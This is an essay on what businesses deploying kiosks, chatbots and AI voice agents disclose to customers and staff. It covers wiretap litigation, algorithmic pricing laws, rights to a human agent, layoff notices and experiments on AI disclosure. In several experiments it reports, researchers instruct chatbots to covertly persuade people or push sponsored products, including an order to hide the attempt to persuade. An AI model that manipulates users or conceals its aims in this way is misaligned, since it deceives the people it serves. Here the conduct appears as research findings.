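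Judges reason from two cases that predate the technology. In the first, a man who taped his own phone call hadn't broken the law, because the other person knew he was listening. In the second, a person who secretly listened to a call between a woman and her ex-husband could be liable, even though the woman had invited the listener. Some judges compare a software vendor to the tape recorder and treat it as an extension of the business. Others consider the vendor more like the secret listener if it could use the conversation for its own purposes.

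When Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's in Delano, California, an automated voice thanked her for calling, and she gave it her name, address and card details. According to her complaint, she didn't know that ConverseNow was on the line, or that its live agents sometimes listen in to finish complex orders. In its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the federal court for Northern California adopted the capability test and let her case proceed. ConverseNow's website and privacy policy had described using calls to improve its products. The court had to assume at that stage that Taylor's allegations were true, and they will probably never reach a trial, because ConverseNow agreed to settle in June 2026 (MLex, *ConverseNow settles proposed privacy class action in US over AI agents*, 2026).

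Taylor sued the vendor, not Domino's, but the Act also covers anyone who helps an eavesdropper. Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) therefore treats the ruling as a warning to restaurants too.

*Ambriz v. Google* concerns an AI service that transcribes customer-service calls to companies such as Verizon and Home Depot and assists their staff. The court at first accepted that Verizon was a telephone company, which the Act exempts, and that Google acted as its agent (*Ambriz v. Google LLC*). After the plaintiffs amended their complaint, the court let the case proceed in February 2025 on the capability reasoning, according to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025).

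The argument has since moved to consent. Google told the court in June 2026 that the companies had informed callers about outside service providers, a disclosure it "strictly requires" of its customers (MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026)). The plaintiffs countered that Google can't rely on consent from other companies' policies (MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026)). Google filed its reply in September, leaving the judge to decide (MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026)).

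A newer case tests whether the recording notice that many callers already hear is enough. The plaintiff in *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* phoned a Chipotle and heard that the call "will be recorded". She argues that the notice didn't tell her that SoundHound, an AI company, would receive her words and use them to improve its own models. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, note that she uses SoundHound's privacy policy as evidence against the company. This gives vendors an incentive to write vaguer policies, which is cheaper than obtaining proper consent or no longer training on customers' calls.

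Defendants have won some of these cases. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled for Papa John's and its call-centre contractor in a case over recorded calls. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026), written for defence lawyers, says the threshold issue was a defence based on internet telephony. A San Francisco court found that Dialpad, a phone-service company whose AI works on customers' calls, was covered by the exemption for telephone companies. That account comes from *S.F. Court Rejects Claims That Dialpad's AI Enhancements Violate Wiretapping Law*, by Keker, Van Nest & Peters, the firm that represented Dialpad.

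Plaintiffs outside California often have a harder time because the federal Wiretap Act generally requires only one party's consent, which the business itself can give. Holland & Knight (2026) describe an Illinois federal case against Heartland Dental that the court dismissed in January 2026, although the plaintiff could try again. The court distinguished it from cases in which companies had used intercepted conversations to target advertising. So what a vendor does with a call afterwards matters under both California law and the federal Wiretap Act.

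### How a price was set

Since 10 November 2025, New York has required any business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set that customer's price to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" (Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025)). The notice must appear on or near every price, offer or advertisement it applies to, and in the same medium (Duane Morris' *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is in Effect*), so a link to a privacy policy isn't enough.

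BCLP's *New York's Sweeping Algorithmic Pricing Reforms* explains that New York's attorney general can seek $1,000 per violation of the state's algorithmic pricing law without showing that anyone lost money, but customers can't sue under it. The law exempts regulated insurers and financial firms, and some transport and delivery services that use location to price a trip. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Countdown to Data Privacy Day* (2026) describes the law as especially relevant to mobile apps and loyalty schemes. Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price* suggests that customers may already have seen the law's disclosure message in food delivery apps.

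The notice can fail to reach customers who pay more. In the earlier example of the coupon that hides a price rise, the notice would probably appear beside the coupon, although the customer who gets it pays no more than before. The customer who now pays $2 more at the counter sees no notice, because the restaurant didn't use his data to set the menu price. The rule also would not have covered Instacart's price tests if, as the company maintains, it assigned prices at random. And the wording doesn't show whether the data raised or lowered the price, or which data the company used.

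Other states are following with bills on personalised pricing, though many may never become law. *Three More States Pass AI Laws* (2026), a small-business blog post, counted such bills in at least eight states. California's new statute on algorithmic pricing, in force since January 2026, amends its antitrust law and addresses a different problem, competition between sellers, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

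### A way to reach a person

Telling customers that they are dealing with a machine is of limited use if they can't reach a person. Under EU Directive 2023/2673, which member states had to apply from 19 June 2026, customers buying financial services at a distance can ask for a person if the bank or insurer uses a chatbot or similar online tool. They can do so before signing the contract, and in justified cases afterwards. The right doesn't cover complaints about food orders or parcel deliveries.

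Spain's customer-service law of December 2025 is much broader. It covers large companies and providers of essential services such as energy and telecommunications. They can't rely on automatic replies alone, and must offer a person to customers who ask for one. The law also sets a target of answering most such calls within three minutes. Companies have until the end of December 2026 to adapt.

The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which US senators introduced in July 2025, would require call centres to disclose their use of AI and to transfer callers to a person in the United States on request. The bill imposes no duty unless it becomes law. T-Mobile's assurance that its staff will help anyone who can't use the app can be enforced without the bill, because a public promise that turned out to be false could itself be deceptive.

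A 2025 ordinance in Long Beach, California, requires large food and drug shops to keep a staffed till open whenever their self-checkouts are running, to provide one employee for every three machines, and to limit self-checkout to 15 items. A shop with six machines therefore needs two attendants and a cashier.

Several supermarkets responded by closing their self-checkouts. Customers there could still use staffed checkouts but lost the faster option, and queues may well have grown. The closures also suggest that some shops found the machines hardly worth running with that many staff, which fits supervisors' evidence that self-checkout saves less when properly staffed. Without payroll data from before and after the change, nobody can tell whether the ordinance added paid hours.

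### Whether jobs are going

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 full-time employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or site closure, whatever the cause. A layoff generally has to affect at least 50 people at one site to count. A restaurant that replaces one cashier with a kiosk does not have to give notice under the act. Neither does a chain that cuts everyone's hours by a tenth or a company that stops replacing people who leave, although self-service and chatbots seem to reduce paid work most often in these ways.

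Since March 2025, New York has required employers to state in layoff notices whether technological innovation or automation contributed to the layoff and, if so, which technology. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that no company had said yes in almost a year. AI may have eliminated few jobs in New York, but the notices aren't convincing evidence of that, because companies decide for themselves what counts as a cause. A firm that expects its bot to take over work next year can honestly describe this year's cuts as restructuring. Still, it is odd that executives credit AI for savings when they speak to investors but don't mention it in these notices.

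In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity bill, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department the jobs they cut, left unfilled or created because of AI. Including unfilled jobs would capture some of what layoff notices miss. But employers would still decide for themselves which changes AI caused, and the reports might leave out outside contractors, such as the agents who answered Klarna's customers.

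European employees can learn more, and earlier, because their representatives have a right to be consulted. A 2002 EU directive requires employers above a size threshold, which each country sets at 50 or 20 employees, to inform and consult staff representatives about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. German works councils also have a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which would almost certainly include a headset that counts how often staff say "thank you".

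The AI Act also requires employers to tell employees and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, but the EU has postponed most of the part of the Act that contains this duty to December 2027. The delay doesn't affect the Act's ban on using AI to infer employees' emotions.

### Who has a right to know what

| Effect | Customers | Staff | Public and authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
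| Work moved to customers | Notice that AI is answering (EU, Maine, Utah on request). Access to a person (EU financial services, Spain). Nothing in these laws about how long the task takes or how often the system fails | Consultation in the EU if their own work changes substantially | Nothing specific in these laws |
| Staffing | Nothing specific in these laws | 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in the US. Consultation in the EU | Layoff notices to the state, with a question about automation in New York |
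| Data | Privacy notices. Consent for voiceprints in Illinois and for listening in on calls in California. Price notice in New York | Privacy notices in the EU and California. German works councils' say over monitoring | Regulators can demand records, as the FTC did from makers of pricing tools |

The securities case against Presto rested on investor protections, which cover what a company tells its shareholders but not what it tells customers placing an order.

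The thin top row matters little for kiosks, where customers can see the work they are doing. It matters more for chatbots, because a company that tracks how many customers give up or come back generally doesn't have to disclose those figures, as long as its advertising doesn't contradict them.

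## Do people notice disclosures, and do they change anything?

Suppose a restaurant put a sign on its kiosk that reads "This screen records what you look at as well as what you buy." The sign helps a customer directly only if she sees it, understands it, believes it and can do something about it, such as walking to the counter. If half of customers see the sign, 80% of those understand it, 80% of those believe it and a quarter of those then order from a person instead, the sign changes what 8% of customers do. Disclosure could also help customers who would never read the sign, because a manager who has to write it may decide that the restaurant doesn't need the data and switch the logging off.

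### One or two readers in a thousand

Very few people see a notice that they have to open. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) tracked the web browsing of 45,091 households for a month, including their visits to 66 software companies. Only 0.1% to 0.2% of shoppers opened the licence agreement for at least one second, and most of those who did left too soon to have read much of it. A larger version of the study, published in 2014, covered 48,154 monthly visitors to 90 companies and found the same rate. Because the agreements were easy to reach, the researchers concluded that the obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding them.

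Some economists have argued that a few customers who read the terms can protect everyone else. In 1979 Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde reasoned that a seller who can't tell readers from non-readers has to offer everyone decent terms to keep the readers' business. In their numerical example, about a third of customers had to be informed. Bakos and colleagues estimated what one buyer-friendly term, maintenance and support, would cost a software company. By their estimate, the company would do better to lose every reader than to offer the term, and that would probably still be true with ten times as many readers.

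The argument is even weaker for ordering apps, because restaurants can use them to tell customers apart. In principle, a restaurant could see who had opened its privacy policy and send those people better offers, so careful readers might protect only themselves.

Software shoppers opened agreements more often when the company was small or the product was free, which is when an unpleasant surprise seems more likely, so they weren't simply careless. Someone ordering from a famous chain may likewise be relying on its reputation, and the need to protect that reputation can restrain a company even if nobody reads its terms.

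### A label that almost everyone saw

People are much more likely to notice a disclosure on the screen itself. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no notice. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. The third saw the same label and the bot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its attempt to persuade.

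Afterwards, 97.8% of the label-only group remembered the label, but it had made no difference to how much their support for the policy changed. Their support rose by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 12.6 points in the group with no notice. Support among people who had seen the instructions moved by only 6.3 points.

The label probably failed because 98% or 99% of people in every group already knew that they had been talking to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% remembered one anyway. The bot's instructions did give people new information, and those who had read them argued back more and rated the chat as more manipulative. The researchers showed the bot's aim, its method and its order to hide the aim together, so we can't tell which mattered most.

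Warning people about a chatbot's motives worked less well in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, little more than chance. With a chatbot told to push the sponsored books, 61.2% did. When the researchers warned shoppers that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, a drop that was not statistically significant.

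The shoppers had less reason to resist than the people discussing policy. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were as good as the others, and a shopper could believe the label and sensibly ignore it. The warning was also general, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr quoted the bot's instructions. But some shoppers did mind once the researchers told them which books were sponsored. When the researchers then repeated an offer of $1 instead of the book, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, and it fell just as much among those who had been warned.

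Customers may also see fewer notices in ordinary life than in an experiment. Twilio's *How to Scale Automation Without Losing Customer Confidence* reports a spring 2026 survey of 7,652 consumers and 660 business leaders. It found that 81% of companies said their AI agents identify themselves immediately, but only 22% of consumers agreed. Twilio sells this kind of software, and the survey can't distinguish companies that exaggerate from customers who missed the notice.

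### What a bot loses by admitting it

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), the best-known experiment on disclosing that a caller is a bot, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a bot or a human. They were customers of a financial-services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Bots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot identified itself at the start, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers became curt and thought the bot knew less and cared less, although it was the same bot.

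A later test found a much smaller loss. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, worked with a Chinese freight platform whose voice bot phoned 11,000 truck drivers. Disclosing at the start that the caller was a bot reduced the drivers' responses by about 11%. This test measured responses, whereas the earlier one measured purchases. The drivers also had a better reason to stay on the line, because the call might bring them work.

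*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) pooled 943 results from 327 studies with 281,954 participants. Customers were often sceptical of robots, chatbots and algorithms, but they chose or bought from them about as readily as from people. The analysis compares machines with people and doesn't isolate the effect of a notice, so it can't show whether disclosure reduces sales. It does suggest that customers who dislike a bot may still buy from it.

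*LLM or Human?* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted individuals and organisations less after learning of their AI use, though people who liked AI lost less trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that trust fell even among people who had already suspected AI. It also cites research that finds this loss of trust where AI and human work are mixed and either could be involved. A restaurant's phone line is one example, since a person may answer one call and a bot the next. A chat window where everyone expects a bot doesn't have this uncertainty, which may be why the label made no difference to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants.

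One large experiment found that an AI label can make people trust information more. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues showed different summaries of customer reviews to 152,634 people on an Asian car-sales website. Adding the label "AI-Generated" to a summary that listed strengths and weaknesses raised dealer appointments from 1,752 to 2,164 but cut car sales from 70 to 38. The researchers think shoppers took both the strengths and the weaknesses more seriously because they believed the AI had gone through all the reviews systematically.

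They call this a backfire, and it was one for the website, but a shopper who took a car's real drawbacks more seriously before spending an average of $62,000 may have been better off. Holtz (2026), in *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, doubts that the effect is general, because the pattern appears in only a couple of the experiment's seven groups. When the summary listed only strengths, the label reduced appointments and left sales almost unchanged.

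Researchers have also suggested ways to reduce the negative effects of disclosure. Luo and colleagues found that disclosing late in the call helped, but the EU now requires the notice by the start of the conversation. *When Sales Agents Aren't Human* (2025) instead recommends disclosing before the conversation begins, then making the bot more sociable with humour, emojis and personal touches. In the truck study, adding "um" and "well" to the bot's speech raised responses, and UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making Voice Chatbots More Effective by Design* reports that this worked about equally well with or without disclosure. A deployer that discloses at the start and adds these words follows the EU rule, but the driver is told that the caller is a machine and then hears it hesitate like a person.

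### The case against making companies disclose

Results like these support a broader criticism of disclosure as a way of protecting people. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of his book with fellow law professor Carl Schneider, Ben-Shahar (2014) argues that mandated disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed" and can do more harm than good. Ben-Shahar and Schneider trace the failure to lawmakers, who like disclosure because it looks like action and offends few people; to companies, which comply in whatever form suits them; and to customers, who lack the time or knowledge to use the information.

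A notice can do harm when it takes the place of stronger protection. A legislature that has required a sign may feel it has dealt with the problem, and a company with a 20-page privacy policy can claim that its customers agreed to everything in it. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) want policymakers to work out which problems need regulation and what would help. If a supermarket understaffed its tills on purpose, a sign admitting it would do little for a shopper in a hurry, but a rule like the one in Long Beach, which requires an open staffed till, would let her pay a cashier.

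### Notices that change the company

The main reply to this case is that disclosure should be judged by how companies respond to it, rather than how customers do. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, reviewed the psychological research and found that disclosure often has little effect on the people who receive it but a significant effect on the companies that have to make it. One reason is that companies overestimate how much attention the public will pay, so they improve their conduct in advance. They call this the telltale heart effect, after Edgar Allan Poe's story about a murderer who is sure that everyone can hear his victim's heart.

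They also found that disclosure can make companies behave worse. An adviser who has admitted a conflict of interest may feel free to push clients harder, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Similarly, a chain whose sign mentions data collection could decide it may as well collect everything it can.

Information also influences companies through people whose job is to read it. Instacart dropped its price tests after scrutiny by a think tank, Tim Hortons its location tracking after scrutiny by a journalist, and Commonwealth Bank its 45 redundancies after scrutiny by a union. None of these changes began with a customer reading a notice, so they are better evidence for giving information to journalists, regulators and unions than for posting signs. In the case against ConverseNow, a document that hardly any caller would have opened was used as evidence in court.

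Disclosing employees' identities to customers can also change how they work. Temple University's *Two-sided Impacts of Identity Disclosure in e-Customer Service Platforms* describes two field experiments on an online complaint system. Staff responded faster and more effectively when they knew customers could see who they were, and customers were more satisfied and trusting. But when the system revealed staff members' ethnic backgrounds, customers preferred those from the majority group. A company that names its remote workers to be open with customers could expose them to this preference.

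Ryan Buell, who studies service operations at Harvard Business School, has found benefits in showing customers the work behind a service. In experiments he published with Michael Norton in 2011, people using a simulated travel website sometimes preferred waiting for results to getting identical results at once, as long as the site showed the search in progress. In his later research with Tami Kim and Chia-Jung Tsay, when customers and cooks in a university cafeteria could see each other on video screens, customers rated the food more highly and the cooks worked faster.

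This is encouraging for disclosure about staffing, since a restaurant can show customers the people who are still there. A kiosk removes the cashier and also hides the kitchen crew, and a screen showing who is cooking might restore some of the goodwill that shoppers in Nusrat and Huang's experiments felt towards cashiers. Buell and Norton named their effect the "labor illusion", and showing work can also mislead customers, because a company can display a progress bar for work that nobody is doing.

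### Whoever discloses first

If disclosure reduces sales, a company that follows a voluntary norm before its rivals do loses customers to them. Suppose two pizza chains each take 1,000 phone orders a week through a bot that sounds human. If only one tells callers they are talking to a bot, it loses 110 orders, an 11% drop like the one among the truck drivers. Of those callers, 80 order from the other chain and 30 cook at home. If both chains tell callers, the 80 have no reason to switch, and each chain loses only 30 orders.

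| Weekly orders for one chain | Rival says nothing | Rival tells callers |
|---|---|---|
| It says nothing | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| It tells callers | 890 | 970 |

A chain gets 110 more orders by not disclosing, whatever its rival does. If a rule makes both chains disclose, each loses 30 orders instead of 110, which is the best commercial argument for the rule. But each chain would still get fewer orders with the rule (970) than without it (1,000), so neither has a sales reason to ask for it.

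Telling customers that they are talking to a bot should put fewer of them off as they come to expect bots. If 98% of callers already assumed they were talking to one, a notice could hardly drive many away. Negative reactions to learning what the bot is for are likely to last longer. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants thought worse of the campaign's methods after reading the bot's instructions, and wanted stronger penalties for it. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (2026) cites research by Farmer and Harding in which signs of a profit motive could lower what people would pay for products recommended by an AI, compared with products recommended by a person. Deployers therefore have little to fear from disclosing that they use a bot and rather more from disclosing that it has been told to upsell, though many customers already assume it has.

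If customers discover that a chain has deceived them by staying silent, its honest rivals may lose orders too. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that pointed out an AI adviser's manipulative tactics to people as they used it. People who saw these warnings rated the adviser's good intentions at 3.5 on average, against 5.0 among people who used it without the interface, and said they would rely on its advice less. After the researchers revealed the adviser's true incentive to everyone, both groups trusted AI in general less than they had before the study.

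Even under disclosure rules, deployers can still be tempted to write misleading notices. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit, because only the deployer knows what it has told its bot to do.

### Short notices, and the untested ones

The evidence favours notices that are short, appear at the point of use and tell people something they didn't already assume. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people news stories with no AI notice, a one-line notice or a detailed notice. Only the detailed notice lowered their trust, but both notices made them check sources more often. The sample was small and the study tested news readers, not customers, but the result fits Loewenstein and colleagues' conclusion that simple, standard and vivid formats work best.

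Schwartz had earlier argued that a few readers could influence sellers' terms. In *The No-Reading Problem* (2014), he and Ian Ayres proposed that sellers could enforce an unexpected, unfavourable term only if they had put it in a standard warning box, with the most important terms first. The box would leave out terms that customers already expect, to keep it short enough to read. A kiosk's box would disclose that the kiosk records what the customer nearly bought, but not that it records purchases.

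A notice also needs to offer a choice. Twilio found that 78% of consumers had tried to get past an AI agent to a person, while only 47% of companies offered an easy way to do it. Customers of the other companies may learn that they are talking to a machine but can't easily reach a person. People can also act on waiting times, and showing them raised chatbot use in experiments by Kagan and colleagues, so a useful notice can help the deployer too. In *Justification for AI Use*, Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered a trial with 8,000 customers to test whether an AI caller books more appointments if it explains why an AI is calling, for example that customers can get an earlier appointment.

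None of these experiments tested a notice about staffing or about the customer's own work. The closest evidence is *Moderating Role of Perceived Staff-Replacement Likelihood on Self-Ordering Kiosk Adoption* (2026), which examined what customers already believed, not how they responded to a notice. Customers who thought kiosks were likely to replace staff relied more on how secure the kiosk seemed when deciding whether to use it. They may have worried that nobody would be around to sort out a wrong charge. Of the links the study examined, this was the only one that changed significantly with the belief, so it could be a chance result.

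Customers might respond to a staffing notice by asking about card security, going to the counter out of sympathy or ignoring it. A chain could find out by putting a truthful sign, such as "We have kept the same number of staff hours since installing these kiosks", in 20 of its restaurants and comparing the change in kiosk use there with the change at 20 similar restaurants without the sign.

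## What should a deployer disclose, to whom and when?

What a deployer should disclose depends on who receives the information and what that person can still do about it. For example, a sign about staff hours would reach customers, but the crew have more at stake and need to hear about a change before the kiosks arrive. In 2025 and 2026, unions, consumer groups, trade associations and regulators argued over four approaches: a label on the machine, a short notice where customers choose, a yearly public account, and firm duties that protect people whether or not they read anything.

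### A label or a notice

The narrowest approach requires deployers only to tell customers when a machine is answering. This duty costs little to meet and is easy to check. California's AB 410, which stalled in 2025, took this approach. A broader bill, AB 1609, combined the label with access to a human agent. The industry group Internet Works opposed it, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) quotes its objections. The group argued that a company offering a chatbot to a few users might have to provide human support to all of them, and that deadlines would push agents to hurry. It doesn't object to the label in the quoted passage.

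Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026 (*Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards*, 2026). From January 2027 it will apply to businesses with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (Faisal, *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*, 2026). Legislators apparently agreed that a label alone was not enough. Most people in a chat window already know what they are talking to, and a label on a touchscreen would be pointless.

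In February 2026 the Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) and 14 other organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to make businesses disclose personalised pricing. They argued that disclosure would let shoppers make informed decisions and stop honest businesses losing out to rivals that secretly used personal data. The FTC's August proposal, *Enforcement Policy Statement re Personalized Pricing*, goes further than New York's one-sentence warning. Under it, where customers expect one price for everyone, a business should disclose that the price is personalised, the basis for it and the types of data it used.

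Consumer Reports welcomed the proposal but objected to relying on it, arguing that shoppers shouldn't have to read a detailed disclosure on each item to avoid paying more. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), trade groups including the National Retail Federation and FMI object that retailers don't use personal data to raise prices, and that broad disclosure rules would discourage ordinary loyalty schemes.

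### A yearly account

Some campaigners would rather have companies report to the public. United for Respect, which campaigns for retail workers and holds Walmart shares, asked Walmart to report on how it addresses and measures the effects of AI and automation on its workforce. Ava Williams, a night worker at a Walmart in Spokane, Washington, spoke for the proposal at the June 2026 shareholders' meeting. She blamed AI-driven standards for "injuries, burnout, and high turnover", as Brown and Tabassum report for Reuters.

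Walmart shareholders rejected a proposal to require a report on AI's workplace impact, with about 4.95% of votes in favour, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Shareholders Reject Bid to Require AI Workplace Impact Report*. A nearly identical proposal at the restaurant chain Chipotle won 18.65%, according to the investor network PRI's *Report on adoption of automation at CHIPOTLE MEXICAN GRILL, INC*.

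The best argument for a yearly account is that unions, journalists and researchers would read it, and scrutiny from such groups has already changed what companies do. The account's weakness is that the company writes it. Both shareholder proposals asked for a report on "principles", which a company could fill with good intentions and no figures. Senators Warner and Hawley's bill is harder to satisfy with generalities because it would require quarterly reports of job effects (Office of Senator Warner, 2025).

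### Duties that don't need readers

Retail unions mostly want rules about what shops do. UFCW's *Staffed Stores Safer Communities* calls for at least one staffed checkout in every shop at all times. In June 2026 Rhode Island became the first American state to regulate staffing at self-checkouts. From January 2027 its grocery shops must have one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. (Rosenquist and Stilley, 2026, *From Long Beach to Providence*). The main advantage of rules like these over notices is that shoppers benefit without having to read anything.

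After a written warning, a Rhode Island shop can be liable for four hours of a clerk's wages for each day it breaks the rule. At $20 an hour that is $80, while closing one required till for the 12 hours saves $240 in wages, so a shop could save money by breaking the rule and paying the fine. The state does have a stronger remedy, because failing to correct violations also breaks its law on deceptive trade practices.

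Opponents say such rules raise costs and take away something customers like. The California Grocers Association warned that a similar bill could push up grocery prices, according to Kiosk Marketplace (2025). The bill's author replied that nothing in it called for higher prices, but somebody would still have to pay the extra wages. In Rhode Island, the head of a local chamber of commerce argued that many shoppers prefer self-checkout. Legislators there weakened the proposed rule from one staffed till per machine in a 2023 version of the bill to one for every two machines in a 2025 version, according to Legal Newsline.

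Legal duties can also cover how deployers use customer data. Maryland and New Jersey have banned personalised pricing of groceries, according to GALA's *FTC Proposes Personalized Pricing Enforcement Policy*. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, had testified in favour of Maryland's ban. Business groups in New Jersey warned that limits could lead to fewer discounts and higher base prices (Redmond, 2026, *Proposed NJ surveillance pricing ban gets mixed feedback*).

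The earlier burger example shows that either side can be right. If the burger costs $5 to make, a ban on personal coupons would leave the thriftier customer without one, but if it costs $3, the ban would save the other customer $2. A ban therefore helps customers most where the restaurant has plenty of room to cut its price.

### Four tests for each item

An item is worth disclosing if it matters to the recipient, the recipient can act on it, and the deployer knows it or can easily find it out. It should also be hard to game, so that a deployer can't comply and still mislead people.

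| Item | Is it material? | Does the deployer know? | Can the recipient act? | Is it hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine is answering | On the phone, often. In a chat window, rarely | Yes | Only if she can reach a person | Mostly |
| Data and its uses | Yes, beyond the purchases she expects | Only if its vendors have told it | Yes, at the counter or without a phone number | Not if the wording is "may collect" |
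| Personalised prices | Yes | Yes | Yes, by looking for a better price | Only with an honest price to compare |
| Remote human workers | Yes, if they hear private details | Sometimes only the vendor does | Yes, by ordering another way | Only if every paid helper counts |
| Staffed alternative | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, since a till can be open and very slow |
| Planned staffing changes | To staff, very. To customers, a little | The planned hours, yes. The cause, less often | Staff can | Hours are, explanations aren't |
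| Tasks moved to customers | At a kiosk, she can see them. With a chatbot, yes | Only if it tracks failures | Yes, by choosing a person | The resolution rate is harder to game than containment |

A voice agent should tell telephone callers that it is automated, but only if it also tells them how to reach a person. It should therefore open with both: "I'm an automated assistant. Say 'person' at any time to speak to our staff."

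A notice about data should make specific claims that could be proved false, such as "This screen records what you look at, and we delete the record after 30 days." "We may collect usage information" is too vague, because it is true however much or little the company collects. A short notice can't cover everything. One shopper who asked the American supermarket group Kroger for her data received a 62-page profile, according to Consumer Reports. The notice should state the most surprising fact and leave the rest to a separate document for people who want it.

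Vague wording also makes price notices less useful. Steptoe's *I Always Feel Like Somebody's Watching Me* reports that the FTC thinks the phrase "specially selected" is probably inadequate. The FTC would be more likely to accept a complete and accurate explanation that the price reflects what the business thinks the customer will pay, based on purchases through her account. But even that explanation doesn't tell her whether she is paying more or less than other people, which Consumer Reports thinks she needs to know.

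The comparison should be with what customers paid, which is harder to fake than an "original" price that a business can invent. Suppose half the buyers pay $8 for a burger at the counter and half pay $6 with a personal coupon. The app could show "Your price $6, average paid last month $7", and the menu board "$8, average paid last month $7". The board is more useful because it reaches the customers paying more, whom New York's notice misses. It shows that others paid less, though not what the restaurant would charge without the app.

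The Keep Call Centers in America bill would require agents outside the United States to disclose their location and transfer the customer on request, and would require companies to certify each year that they comply, according to the Office of Senator Gallego's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025). An agent's country matters little to someone ordering a pizza, and disclosing it could expose the agent to prejudice. The customer has more reason to care whether a stranger can hear her card number. A voice agent that relies on people should therefore tell callers that staff or contractors may listen and finish the order. The yearly report should count every order in which any paid person helped, wherever that person was, because Presto could claim to need no help from restaurant staff while relying heavily on agents abroad.

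A deployer can easily promise a staffed alternative, then restrict it so much that some customers can't use it. Ulrich reports the Canadian union's claim that some grocers limit cashiers to cash transactions, so customers with only a card can't use the staffed till. California's new chatbot law calls for large businesses to make a good-faith effort to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes or book an appointment.

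The California committee's analysis suggests that this is too slow for most people. It cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of that group, or about 13% of all respondents, would wait 11 minutes or more. A company could therefore comply fully by connecting every caller to a person in 14 minutes, and most callers would still end up using the chatbot. Deployers should publish how long people wait for the staffed option and charge the same price for it as for the automated one. Because a notice about the staffed option is useless if nobody is there to help, a duty to staff it matters more than a duty to disclose it.

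Staffing changes affect staff most. California's SB 1446, a 2024 bill that failed, would have required grocery and drug shops to give staff, their unions and the public 60 days' notice of new technology and its purpose, and a further notice if the purpose changed. The bill's first version covered any technology that might "significantly impact" a worker's core job. In *Grocery retail store and retail drug establishment employees* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that this could include a better refrigerator. The committee proposed covering only technology that eliminates, automates or electronically monitors core job functions. That would also be a sensible trigger for voluntary notice.

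California did enact a law on layoff notices, on 30 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). If AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must give the number and type of jobs, the functions it is automating and the kind of technology, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The state will publish a summary every quarter. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's union federation, counted it among four new laws that "put guardrails on AI at work" in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). But the law applies only to workplaces with at least 75 people, and a mass layoff means at least 50 of them, so a restaurant with 20 employees could replace every cashier with kiosks without sending a notice.

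Before using a chatbot, customers would benefit from knowing what it is good at and how long staff take to answer, for example: "Best for order status and small refunds. For anything else, our staff answer in about six minutes." Customers don't need a notice that a kiosk makes them do the ordering.

### Before the contract and before the first tap

Employers should tell staff about new machines while the plan can still change, before signing the contract if possible and at least 60 days before installation. A cashier who finds out on installation day has no time to train for a kitchen job or ask her union to negotiate.

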